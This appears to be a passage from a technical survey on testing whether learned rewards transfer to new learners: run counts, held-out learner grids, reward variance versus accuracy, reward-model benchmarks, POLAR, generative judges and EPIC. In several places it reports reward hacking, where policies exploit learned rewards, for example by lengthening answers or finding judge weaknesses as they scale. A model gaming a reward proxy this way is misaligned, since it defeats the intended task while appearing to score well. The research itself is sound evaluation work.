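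To detect a true difference $\Delta$ between two methods with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about $16(\sigma/\Delta)^2$ independent runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a standard deviation of about 5 points in reinforcement learning on language models, so detecting a 5-point gain takes about 16 runs per method, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99. In a retraining test, each signal counts as one independent run. In the invented example, the average of five learners has a standard deviation of 24 points across signals, so detecting a 20-point difference between two reward-learning methods would take about 23 signals per method.

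Close agreement among a few runs is weak evidence of reliability. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained each method with 20 seeds. On two tasks the confidence interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from all 20, because the first runs happened to agree.

Rare failures are the bigger danger for learned rewards. Patterson and colleagues describe a simple task on which about 5% of runs of a standard algorithm fail badly. An experiment with ten runs has about a 60% chance of missing that failure, and the same chance of missing a loophole in the reward that one new agent in twenty finds.

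Averages can also hide failures that did occur. In Space Invaders, three of Gaspard's agents scored between 271 and 284 and the other two scored 19 and 34, so none scored near the mean of 178. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran two algorithms 100 times on each of 59 tasks, and only about a third of the score distributions were compatible with a bell curve. They recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, along with individual learning curves. A standard error can't replace this range, because it shrinks as runs are added even if the scores stay equally spread out.

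*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It gives much narrower confidence intervals than the median when combining many games. But Patterson and colleagues warn that it can discard the failures that matter. In a retraining test, those failures may be the main finding.

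### Reading a grid of learners

A second invented example has two frozen rewards, P and Q, and four learners. The source design uses SAC with a small network. The three held-out learners use a larger network, PPO, or both.

| Learner | Floor | Ceiling | Score with P | Score with Q | Normalized, P | Normalized, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source design | 100 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 850 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
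| Larger network | 100 | 1,300 | 820 | 940 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| PPO | 50 | 850 | 450 | 570 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Larger network and PPO | 50 | 1,050 | 150 | 650 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Q's raw score rises from 850 to 940 with the larger network, which looks like an improvement. But that network could have reached 1,300 with the true reward, so its normalized score falls. The grid reduces to four numbers for each reward:

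| Summary | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Source design | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Mean of held-out learners | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Worst held-out learner | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Mean transfer gap | 0.50 | 0.10 |

P is better for someone who will only retrain the source design, and Q is better for someone who will publish the reward for unknown users. If a share $p$ of future runs will use the source design and the rest are spread evenly over the other three, P has the higher expected score only when $0.90p + 0.40(1-p) > 0.75p + 0.65(1-p)$, or when $p$ is above 62.5%. If a single failure would do serious harm, the worst case matters more than either average. Someone who has already settled on PPO with a small network can ignore the summaries and read that row.

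The mean depends on which learners are included. Without the last learner, P's held-out mean would be 0.55 instead of 0.40. The worst case tends to be too low because it is the lowest of several noisy averages, and adding learners pushes it lower. The worst learner is therefore worth retraining with new seeds before drawing conclusions from its score. Agarwal and colleagues found that the ranking of well-known Atari algorithms changed with the summary statistic, which is a good reason to publish the whole grid.

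With five runs per cell and a standard deviation of 0.30 between runs, P's lead of 0.15 on the source design has a standard error of 0.19, so it could easily be luck. Q's lead of 0.25 on the held-out learners is better supported, because it averages over 15 runs per reward and has a standard error of 0.11. These standard errors leave out noise in the floors and ceilings. An error in one learner's ceiling moves the scores of P and Q in the same direction, so it rarely affects which is better, but it directly changes the transfer gap, which compares learners with different ceilings.

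### Showing that a gap is small

A difference that isn't statistically significant does not show that a signal transfers, because a small experiment can miss a large gap. Knopov and Shvai recommend setting a margin before the experiment and concluding that two methods are equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely inside it. In their case study, two runs per method had about a 3% chance of passing this test. Passing it 80% of the time would take about 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

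Training both designs on the same signals can make the comparison more precise. In the first invented example, the gap between the two designs has a standard error of 10.8 points if each gets its own ten signals. If they share ten signals, and a good signal helps both equally, the differences between signals cancel and the standard error falls to 6.0. But a signal that suits one design may not suit the other. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), which studies the same idea in economic simulations, finds that pairing helps only when the paired outcomes are positively correlated.

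Even with full cancellation, showing that the gap is under 10 points would take about 31 signals, with five learners of each of the two designs per signal, or 310 retraining runs. Most studies can only rule out large gaps, and should report the largest gap within their interval.

### When to score, and when to stop

An early score and a late score can support opposite conclusions. After 500,000 steps, Gaspard's agents almost always failed at Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, and averaged −499. By 4 million steps, four of the five had learned to reach the goal, and the average was −227. With learned rewards, longer training can also make performance worse, as it did for glucose control. One remedy is to choose two scoring points in advance, such as the number of steps the source learner used and several times that number, and report both scores along with the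 full curve.

Reporting a method's best score from any point in training is misleading unless every method is scored the same way. Agarwal and colleagues rescored DER, an older Atari algorithm, with the more generous procedure used for CURL, a newer one. DER had appeared to be worse than CURL, but with this procedure it scored far higher than CURL's published result.

Scores also fluctuate when the reward is correct. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO on seven control tasks with 30 seeds each. They compared the latest policy with the best and worst so far in the early, middle and late phases of training. In 20 of the 21 combinations of task and phase, the typical latest policy scored more than three quarters of the way from the worst to the best. So if an agent trained on a learned reward collapses late in training, but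 the same kind of agent stays stable on the true one, the learned reward is the likely cause. Echevarrieta and colleagues recommend choosing the final policy by its score on separate validation episodes, which requires the true reward.

Experimenters also need a rule for when to stop adding runs. Adding runs until the difference becomes significant produces too many false positives. Mathieu and colleagues' test lets experimenters check the results repeatedly by setting stricter thresholds and a maximum number of runs in advance. In one example with a limit of 30, five runs per algorithm were enough to separate SAC from PPO on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the test reached the limit without finding a difference. In a nested design, each addition should be a new signal with its own learners.

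### Tuning on the held-out learners

If researchers choose the version of a signal that scores best on a held-out learner, that score overestimates the version's performance, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose they test ten equally good versions on five learners each, and scores for the same version have a standard deviation of 30 points between learners. Each version's average score has a standard error of 13.4 points, and the highest of the ten averages will be about 21 points too high on average. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found a strong bias of this kind when researchers choose settings separately for each environment with ten or fewer seeds.

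Patterson and colleagues suggest choosing the version first and then scoring it with new seeds. This removes the 21 points of luck, but it does not make the learner held out again.

### A minimal checklist and a budget

A report of a retraining test should include at least:

- the number of signals, the number of learners per signal, and the rule for choosing which signals to freeze;
- everything frozen with the signal, such as normalization constants, labels or a learning rate;
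- each learner's architecture, algorithm, optimizer and tuning budget, and whether anyone saw its scores during development;
- the floor and ceiling for each learner, with the number of runs behind them;
- the scoring points and the stopping rule, with a note of any change made after seeing results;
- every individual score, including failed runs, and an interval that treats signals as the independent units;
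- learning curves for the independent criterion and, for a learned reward, for the predicted return.

For a rough budget, let training one learner cost 1 unit and learning one signal cost $c$ units. With $m$ learner designs and $R$ runs for each floor and each ceiling, the total is

$$J(c + mK) + 2mR.$$

Testing ten signals at 4 units each, with two learners per signal in each of four designs and five runs per reference in each design, takes $10(4 + 8) + 40 = 160$ units. Tuning can easily take more. Trying ten settings three times each for the floor, the signal and the ceiling in all four designs adds 360 units.

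Ning and colleagues' cost formula, adapted to several designs, gives the most efficient number of learners per design for each signal:

$$K^* = \frac{\sigma_\ell}{\sigma_s}\sqrt{\frac{c}{m}}.$$

With the invented standard deviations and $c = 4$, this is 3 for one design and 1.5 for four. The exact choice matters little. For one design and 90 units, not counting the reference runs, 15 signals with two learners each give a standard error of 7.5, and ten signals with five each give 7.6. Three signals with 26 learners each also use 90 units but give 12.0. Estimating the two kinds of variation separately requires at least two learners per signal.

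Those standard deviations usually come from a pilot. Knopov and Shvai suggest a pilot of four to six independent runs per method, which here means four to six signals. But a small pilot often underestimates the variation. Using a collection of a thousand trained networks, they found that experiments planned from five-run pilots succeeded only 60% to 66% of the time instead of the intended 80%. Planning with a cautious upper estimate of the variance raised this to 78% to 80%, but required about one and a half times as many runs.

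## Reward models that train one language model well and another badly

Reinforcement learning with a reward model starts from a pretrained language model, usually one already fine-tuned on example answers. In a retraining test of a reward model, the learner $A$ therefore includes a starting checkpoint as well as an architecture, an algorithm and an optimizer. Two learners with the same architecture, algorithm and optimizer can still write very different answers before reinforcement learning begins.

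A policy learns only from scores on answers it writes. Even if a reward model scores an excellent answer correctly, that score has almost no effect on a policy that writes the answer once in a thousand attempts.

### Accuracy and reward variance

Developers usually choose reward models by accuracy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show why that can mislead them. For a prompt $x$, accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the reward model $\hat r$ puts in the same order as the true reward $r$:

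$$\text{acc}(\hat r) = \Pr\big[\operatorname{sign}(\hat r(x,y) - \hat r(x,y')) = \operatorname{sign}(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))\big],$$

where the pair $y, y'$ comes from some chosen collection of answers. Reward variance measures how widely the scores spread over the answers that a policy $\pi$ is likely to write. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy:

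$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb E_{y, y' \sim \pi}\big[(\hat r(x,y) - \hat r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on the distances between them and on the policy, so one reward model has a different variance for each policy it trains. Multiplying every score by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$, so comparing variance between reward models requires scores on a common scale.

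The theory concerns policy-gradient training, which raises the expected score and usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed to raise the expected reward on some prompt by $\gamma$. Razin and colleagues prove that

$$t_\gamma \geq \kappa \cdot \Big(\mathbb E_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0}[\hat r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

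where the average runs over the training prompts. The factor $\kappa$ depends on $\gamma$, the penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound holds whether $\gamma$ refers to the learned reward or the true one.

Low variance slows training because a language model turns its raw outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, and for such policies the gradient of the expected reward shrinks along with the variance. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins. The policy therefore starts on a plateau and takes time to leave it.

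A reward model's accuracy does not determine how well it trains a policy. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, and an almost completely inaccurate one with which training raises it quickly. The inaccurate model scores one good answer far above all others and ranks nearly all the rest wrongly. The policy learns to write the good answer, so the wrong rankings do little harm.

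Second, the best reward model depends on the starting policy. Suppose answers $a$ and $b$ are both good, but one reward model gives a high score only to $a$ and another only to $b$. A policy that often writes $a$ but almost never writes $b$ learns quickly from the first model and very slowly from the second. A policy that mostly writes $b$ instead learns faster from the second. In the theorem, all these policies start with the same expected true reward, so the reversal doesn't come from one policy being better at the start.

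All of these results assume exact gradients and vanishingly small training steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. The lower bound covers ordinary language models, but the proofs of the two consequences cover only tabular policies, which have a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. Those proofs show that such reward models exist, but not that they are common. High variance alone also doesn't guarantee fast training, because the bound only gives a minimum training time.

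### A worked example

Take three possible answers and a reward model that scores them 0, 0.01 and 1, in the correct order. Its accuracy is 100%. One policy writes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, and another with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. For the first policy the mean score is 0.006, and the variance is

$$0.499 \times 0.01^2 + 0.001 \times 1^2 - 0.006^2 \approx 0.001.$$

The same calculation gives about 0.24 for the second policy. The ratio between the two values is about 236, and its cube root is about 6.2, so the first policy's minimum training time is about six times the second's, ignoring constants.

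The actual difference can be much larger. In a tabular policy, the gradient for an answer's adjustable number is the answer's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the mean. For the best answer, this is about 0.001 under the first policy and 0.24 under the second, so the initial push toward that answer is 240 times stronger under the second policy. Sampling widens the difference further. If training draws ten answers to the prompt, the best answer appears at least once about 1% of the time under the first policy and more than 99% of the time under the second.

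Now change the middle score from 0.01 to 0.9. The order is the same and the accuracy is still 100%.

| Policy | Variance with scores 0, 0.01, 1 | Variance with scores 0, 0.9, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.499, 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.203 |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.239 | 0.241 |

The new spacing raises the first policy's variance by a factor of about 200 and hardly affects the second policy's. But a reward model with high variance is useful only if its large differences correspond to real ones. Here, the first policy would mainly learn to replace the worst answer with the middle one, which is a large improvement if the middle answer is really worth 0.9. If it is worth 0.01, switching to it completely raises the expected true reward only from 0.006 to 0.011.

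### Seven rewards and one policy

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model that they had fine-tuned on example answers. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the training prompts came with answers written by the policy itself ("on-policy" answers). The rest came with other models' answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset.

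They built a sixth reward model by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order. They then put all the scores on a common scale. The table shows each reward's variance under the starting policy and its accuracy on the two kinds of answers.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
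| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They trained the policy on each reward three times for six epochs, using a policy-gradient method called RLOO. The squeezed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

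These correlations come from only six reward models. A standard 95% interval for the 0.83 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98, and the interval for the −0.28 includes both strongly negative and strongly positive values. The five trained models also can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations, because ranking them by variance or by accuracy on the policy's answers gives the same order. The squeezed reward does distinguish between them, but the researchers designed it to have low variance. It shows that perfect accuracy is not enough, but not how often ordinary reward models fail this way.

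The choice of answers for measuring accuracy is a more practical concern. Of the five trained reward models, the one with no on-policy data was the most accurate on UltraFeedback's answers and the least accurate on the policy's. A benchmark of other models' answers would have ranked it first. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind train policies poorly and tend to cause reward hacking, in which the learned reward rises while the true one falls.

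In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. The true reward had lower variance than any of the trained reward models. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. So in a retraining test, the score of an agent trained on the true reward may be a poor upper bound if agents are scored early in training, but a good one if they are scored later.

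Multiplying the scores by a large number raises their variance but does not solve the problem. When the true gradient is small, sampling noise can dominate its estimate, and rescaling amplifies the noise along with the signal. In preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the results.

### The same reward models on several policies

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues tested whether the best reward model changes with the policy. They chose four public reward models with scores from 65.4 to 90.9 on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy benchmark. They used each one to train several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families, with three runs per combination. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed between policies, as the theory predicts, and it was not always the most accurate one.

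Variance alone can't explain why the best reward model changed from policy to policy, because RM-Gemma-2B, the reward model with the lowest benchmark score, had the highest variance for every policy. Each policy also made its largest gain in the reward it was trained on when that reward came from RM-Gemma-2B, but the model was too inaccurate for this to improve the true reward. The policies differed in family, size and earlier fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters.

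Because a reward model can train one language model well and another badly, no single ranking of reward models can be right for every user. The same objection applies to any measure of distance between reward functions that doesn't account for the policy.

### Good judges that failed to teach

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor to the earlier benchmark and checked whether a reward model's score predicts its usefulness. In most of the benchmark's tests, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four.

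Malik and colleagues first looked at best-of-N sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It involves no training, so only the order of the scores matters, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this use. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned on example answers, write 16 answers to each question, then had 113 reward models choose among the answers. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

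Training gave different results. The researchers used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. Before training, that model averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. The table groups the reward models by the model they were built from and by the prompts in their preference data. The best-of-16 scores use a different set of tasks, so they can be compared only with each other.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 score | Tulu after PPO |
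|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but poor reward models | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Tulu, other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine decent, matched reward models, those with higher benchmark scores did not produce visibly better results after training. The reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score produced the highest result, 60.7. The benchmark did identify the very bad reward models, some of which the researchers had deliberately trained on reversed preferences.

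The three reward models built from Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark and best-of-16 scores of the 17, yet training on them improved Tulu by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. With the same preference data, learning rate and number of epochs, a reward model built from Tulu brought the policy to 60.4, while two built from Llama Instruct brought it to 54.5 and 55.8. The prompts mattered less than the starting model, as reward models built from Tulu but trained only on another preference dataset, Skywork, lost roughly one to four points compared with the matched ones.

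Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have the same architecture and descend from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, separating only after pretraining, so this isn't an architecture effect like those in dataset distillation. All 17 reward models also used the same tokenizer as the policy, because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement. However, reward models built from a later stage of Tulu's own training, after reinforcement learning, worked about as well as those built from the exact starting policy.

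The best-of-16 results narrow down the possible causes. In that test, the Llama-based reward models were choosing among answers from the same Tulu model that they later failed to improve, so they could recognize good answers from the starting policy. The failure must have another cause, perhaps how far apart they placed the scores or how they scored the new kinds of answers that Tulu produced as it changed. Malik and colleagues did not report reward variance for these runs, so the first possibility remains open.

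A third possible explanation is that a Llama-based reward model pushes Tulu towards Llama's style instead of towards better answers. On 977 prompts with answers from eight language models, reward models tended to rank answers from their own base model or a related model higher than other reward models did. Nobody has tested whether this preference is strong enough to explain the loss.

Uneven tuning is unlikely to explain why a reward model trains one language model well and another badly. The researchers tried several settings for each reward model, plus an additional penalty strength for the mismatched ones, and reported the best checkpoint. Performance could still have collapsed later in training, which best-checkpoint scores would not show.

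The largest gap in the evidence is that the 17 reward models were each used to train the same policy. As the ImageNet grid of teachers and students showed, a low score can mean that a teacher is a bad match for one student or that it is bad for every student. Telling these apart would require training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same reward models. If the Llama-based reward models then gave better results than the others, the lineage explanation would be much stronger.

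### Reward models that worked across families

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, did train several policies on the same reward models, with more encouraging results. Their own method, POLAR, gives the reward model a reference answer along with the answer to be scored. During pretraining on answers from a large and varied pool of language models, the reward model learns to tell whether two answers came from the same model. Fine-tuning on human rankings then teaches it which differences people care about.

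Four policies from three families were trained using PPO, with rewards from two POLAR models and five conventional reward models. The table shows by how many points each policy's average score over 20 benchmarks changed.

| Reward model | InternLM3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR-7B | +6.7 | +9.0 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| POLAR-1.8B | +6.1 | +5.4 | +5.4 | +4.1 |
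| WorldPM-72B | +4.0 | +2.3 | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| Skywork-27B | +1.9 | +2.1 | +2.9 | +2.2 |
| Skywork-8B | +1.4 | +1.9 | +2.1 | +1.6 |
| InternLM2-20B | +1.6 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| InternLM2-7B | +1.3 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

The top four reward models rank in the same order for every policy, so testing them only on Qwen2.5-7B would have led to the right choice for the other three policies. This ranking is much more stable than the one Razin and colleagues found with their four reward models.

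Lineage may still have a weak effect. The two InternLM2 reward models did best on the InternLM policy, which was the only one where the 20B version beat Skywork-8B. But the differences are small, and the other rows show no clear pattern. Skywork-8B, which descends from Llama 3.1 8B, helped the Llama policy no more than it helped Qwen2.5-7B. Both POLAR models started from InternLM models, but POLAR-7B helped Llama the most, while POLAR-1.8B helped InternLM3-8B the most.

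POLAR sees a reference answer during training and the other reward models don't, so its lead over them doesn't measure the reward signal alone. Dou and colleagues separated the effects of the references and POLAR's special pretraining on InternLM3-8B, which started at 56.5. A 7B reward model with neither brought it to 59.7, adding references brought it to 60.8, and adding the pretraining brought it to 63.2. Fine-tuning the policy directly on the reference answers left it at 56.4, so good examples alone don't explain the gains.

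These results do not refute Malik and colleagues' warning. Most of the conventional reward models in the table produced gains of 2 points or less, about as much as the mismatched models gave Tulu. Dou and colleagues did not build a conventional reward model from each policy, so we can't tell how much more the policies would have gained from matched ones. Their table does show that a frozen reward model can produce sizeable gains in policies from several families, at least when it is given a reference answer.

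The POLAR results also give another reason to distrust preference accuracy. POLAR-1.8B and POLAR-7B were about equally good at predicting human preferences. Language models trained with POLAR-7B scored higher, by only 0.6 points for InternLM3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B but by 3.6 for Llama. A retraining test that used only Qwen2.5-7B would therefore have missed most of the difference seen with Llama.

### Accurate judges and larger policies

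Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) reported a similar split in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. A generative reward model is a language model that reads two texts and writes a verdict on which is better. The study compared "Thinking" judges, which reason in writing before the verdict, with "Answer-Only" judges, which give the verdict at once. The task was creative writing, and all the judges and policies were Qwen3 models.

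The "Gold" reference was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. It labelled pairs of human-written stories, and the smaller judges learned from those labels. Each smaller judge then trained a policy through online direct preference optimization (DPO). In each round, the policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge picks one, and the update makes the chosen story more likely relative to the other. The Gold judge compared the resulting policies, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead normally means winning about 64% of comparisons.

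The Thinking judges agreed with the Gold labels more often at every size. But the Answer-Only judge trained the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. Across all eight, its policies peaked an average of 126 points higher, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in five settings.

Accuracy also wasn't a reliable way to choose the best checkpoint of a single judge. One 4B Thinking judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3% during training, but a checkpoint from shortly before the end, with 79.2% accuracy, was better for training a language model than the final one.

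The part of the study most useful for retraining tests kept the same two 4B judges and changed only the size of the policy. The table shows how far ahead the policy trained by the Answer-Only judge was at its peak.

| Policy size | Answer-Only lead in Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The Thinking judge was slightly ahead with the smallest policy, though within the noise, and far behind with the largest. Under this judge, the 0.6B and 1.7B policies reached their best ratings near the end of about 460 training steps, while the 4B policy peaked around step 320 and the 8B policy around step 130, and both then declined. One plausible reason is that larger policies find a judge's weaknesses sooner, as Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt saw with hand-written rewards. A judge tested only on a small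 policy could therefore look safe but fail when used to train a larger one.

The Gold judge is a weak point in this evidence. It is an Answer-Only Qwen3 model, so it and the Answer-Only judges may share preferences that human readers lack. The researchers asked a different, much larger Qwen3 model to compare 80 pairs of stories. It chose the story from Answer-Only training in 42 pairs, which is too close to even to settle the question. High Gold ratings also did not guarantee varied writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best Answer-Only checkpoint had the same opening line.

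The comparison also doesn't isolate reasoning as the cause, because the Thinking judges were trained with reinforcement learning and the Answer-Only judges with supervised fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain the result either, since it covers policy-gradient training and this study used DPO.

### Reusing a reward model or repeating its recipe

Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model, meaning the preference data and settings that produced it, instead of downloading the finished model. The developer would apply that recipe to a model of the same lineage as the policy. The difference between reusing a recipe and reusing a finished reward model affects what a successful experiment on a second policy can show.

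Let $P$ be a procedure for producing reward models, and $P(A)$ the reward model it produces when built for learner $A$. Someone with a different learner $B$ has two options. Reusing the reward gives a trained model that scores $V(T_B(P(A)))$. Repeating the recipe gives one that scores $V(T_B(P(B)))$. The cost of reuse is

$$V(T_B(P(B))) - V(T_B(P(A))).$$

Both terms use the same learner, so this comparison, unlike the transfer gap, needs no floor or ceiling. In Malik and colleagues' closest comparison, $B$ is Tulu, $P(B)$ is the reward model built from Tulu, and $P(A)$ is one of the two built from Llama Instruct. Reuse lowers Tulu's score by 4.6 to 5.9 points, which is most of the 6.3 points that Tulu gained from the reward built for it.

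Studies that report success on a new family of models often repeat the reward-learning procedure on that family. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, learn a reward from example answers with a method called PARED. A simple classifier learns to distinguish the examples from the policy's answers using eight features, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and length. The policy receives reward for answers that resemble the examples, and the classifier keeps learning from the policy's recent answers.

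Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B on the examples produced a model that won 79.0% of decided comparisons with the original, and PARED raised this to 85.8%. On Gemma 3-4B, a model from another family, the figures were 50.1% and 61.8%, and the whole improvement came from answers written for children rather than adults. This is evidence that the recipe carries over, though unevenly. Because Gemma had its own classifier, refitted to its own answers, the experiment doesn't show whether a reward fitted to Qwen would work on Gemma.

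A recipe can work well even though a frozen copy of its reward fails, as happened in the Atari games and in an experiment on Qwen. Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifier to the fine-tuned Qwen model's initial answers and then froze it. The policy trained on this frozen reward won only 58.1% of comparisons, worse than before reinforcement learning. The reward gave higher scores to longer answers, and the average length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens. After length was removed from the features, the policy trained on the frozen reward won 83.7% of comparisons, and the one trained on the continually refitted reward won 84.6%.

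Some training methods deliberately fit the reward to one policy. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy on written pass-or-fail criteria for each question. A language model writes the criteria by comparing the policy's answers with those of stronger models, so the criteria target what this policy leaves out. The method then keeps only questions and criteria for which the starting policy passes 20% to 50% of the time. The criteria stay fixed during training, and another language model judges whether each answer meets them.

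Reward variance helps explain the filter. A criterion that the policy passes with probability $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which lies between 0.16 and 0.25 in the chosen range and falls to about 0.05 when $p$ is 95%. A criterion that every answer fails has no variance, so the policy learns nothing from it. In one of the paper's examples, a question about safe testosterone levels was rewritten to ask for a figure from a particular medical guideline, and all four sampled answers failed all six criteria. A rewrite built around a realistic medical case had 13 criteria, ten of which some answers passed and others failed.

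Fitting the criteria to the policy raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 71.0 to 76.5 on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard, a test of answer quality. The score reached only 71.1 when the criteria came from the stronger models' answers alone, and it fell to 69.7 without the pass-rate filter. On creative-writing prompts, some of the gain remained under both changes. The trained policy also improved by an average of 6.3 points on tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning that the training had not covered. These tests used the same learner, so they don't measure whether the criteria would also work for a new one.

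The same fit could make the finished criteria less useful for other policies. A stronger policy might already pass most of them, and a policy with different weaknesses would get little feedback on those weaknesses. Training another policy on the criteria written for Qwen2.5-32B would test the signal, whereas writing new criteria from that policy's own answers would test the recipe for producing them. Testing the recipe is enough for a developer who can rebuild the reward for every policy. Anyone who publishes a finished reward model for others to download needs to test the signal, using starting policies from lineages that played no part in building the reward model.

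## Cheaper measures that stand in for retraining

The main objections to retraining are that it takes a lot of compute and that a poor result is hard to interpret. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that a new agent can fail on a good reward if its training algorithm fails to optimize that reward. A good result can also mislead. Suppose a person prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. A new agent will go to A and pass the test. If A later becomes unreachable, an agent optimizing the same reward will go to C, the worst outcome.

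A learner may do badly on a learned reward because of its training algorithm rather than the reward. Training the same learner on the true reward can check for this. If it does well there but badly on the learned reward, it can do the task, and the learned reward is a poor signal for it. The cause may be only bad scaling, which may be easy to fix but is still a defect in a reward meant to train agents. If the learner does badly on both rewards, the test provides no information about the learned reward.

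The true reward can itself be hard to learn from. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) trained agents to reach a goal among bouncing balls. Agents trained on the true reward, which is given only near the goal, averaged 9.6, while those trained with added shaping terms that guide them along the way averaged 12.0, so the shaped reward would have been a better ceiling for comparison.

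All candidate rewards can share one set of control runs, but testing each candidate still requires training new agents on it. Several researchers have therefore looked for ways to compare a learned reward with the true one without training anything.

### How EPIC compares two rewards

Gleave and colleagues' measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares two rewards after removing differences that don't affect behaviour, such as scale. Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't show whether they favour the same behaviour. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the behaviour, while a tiny reward and its negative are almost identical numerically but favour opposite behaviour.

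The first step removes potential shaping. Each reward $R(s,a,s')$ becomes

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are states and an action drawn independently from chosen distributions. Shaping with a potential $\Phi$ lowers every reward for leaving state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$. It lowers the average reward for leaving $s$ by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the change. The term for $s'$ cancels the other half of the shaping, and the last term removes what remains, which is a constant.

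The second step removes differences of scale by using the Pearson correlation $\rho$, which stays the same when someone multiplies a reward by a positive number. The third is to choose the transitions over which to compute that correlation, called the coverage distribution. The distance is then

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho\big(C(R_1),C(R_2)\big)}{2}}.$$

It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

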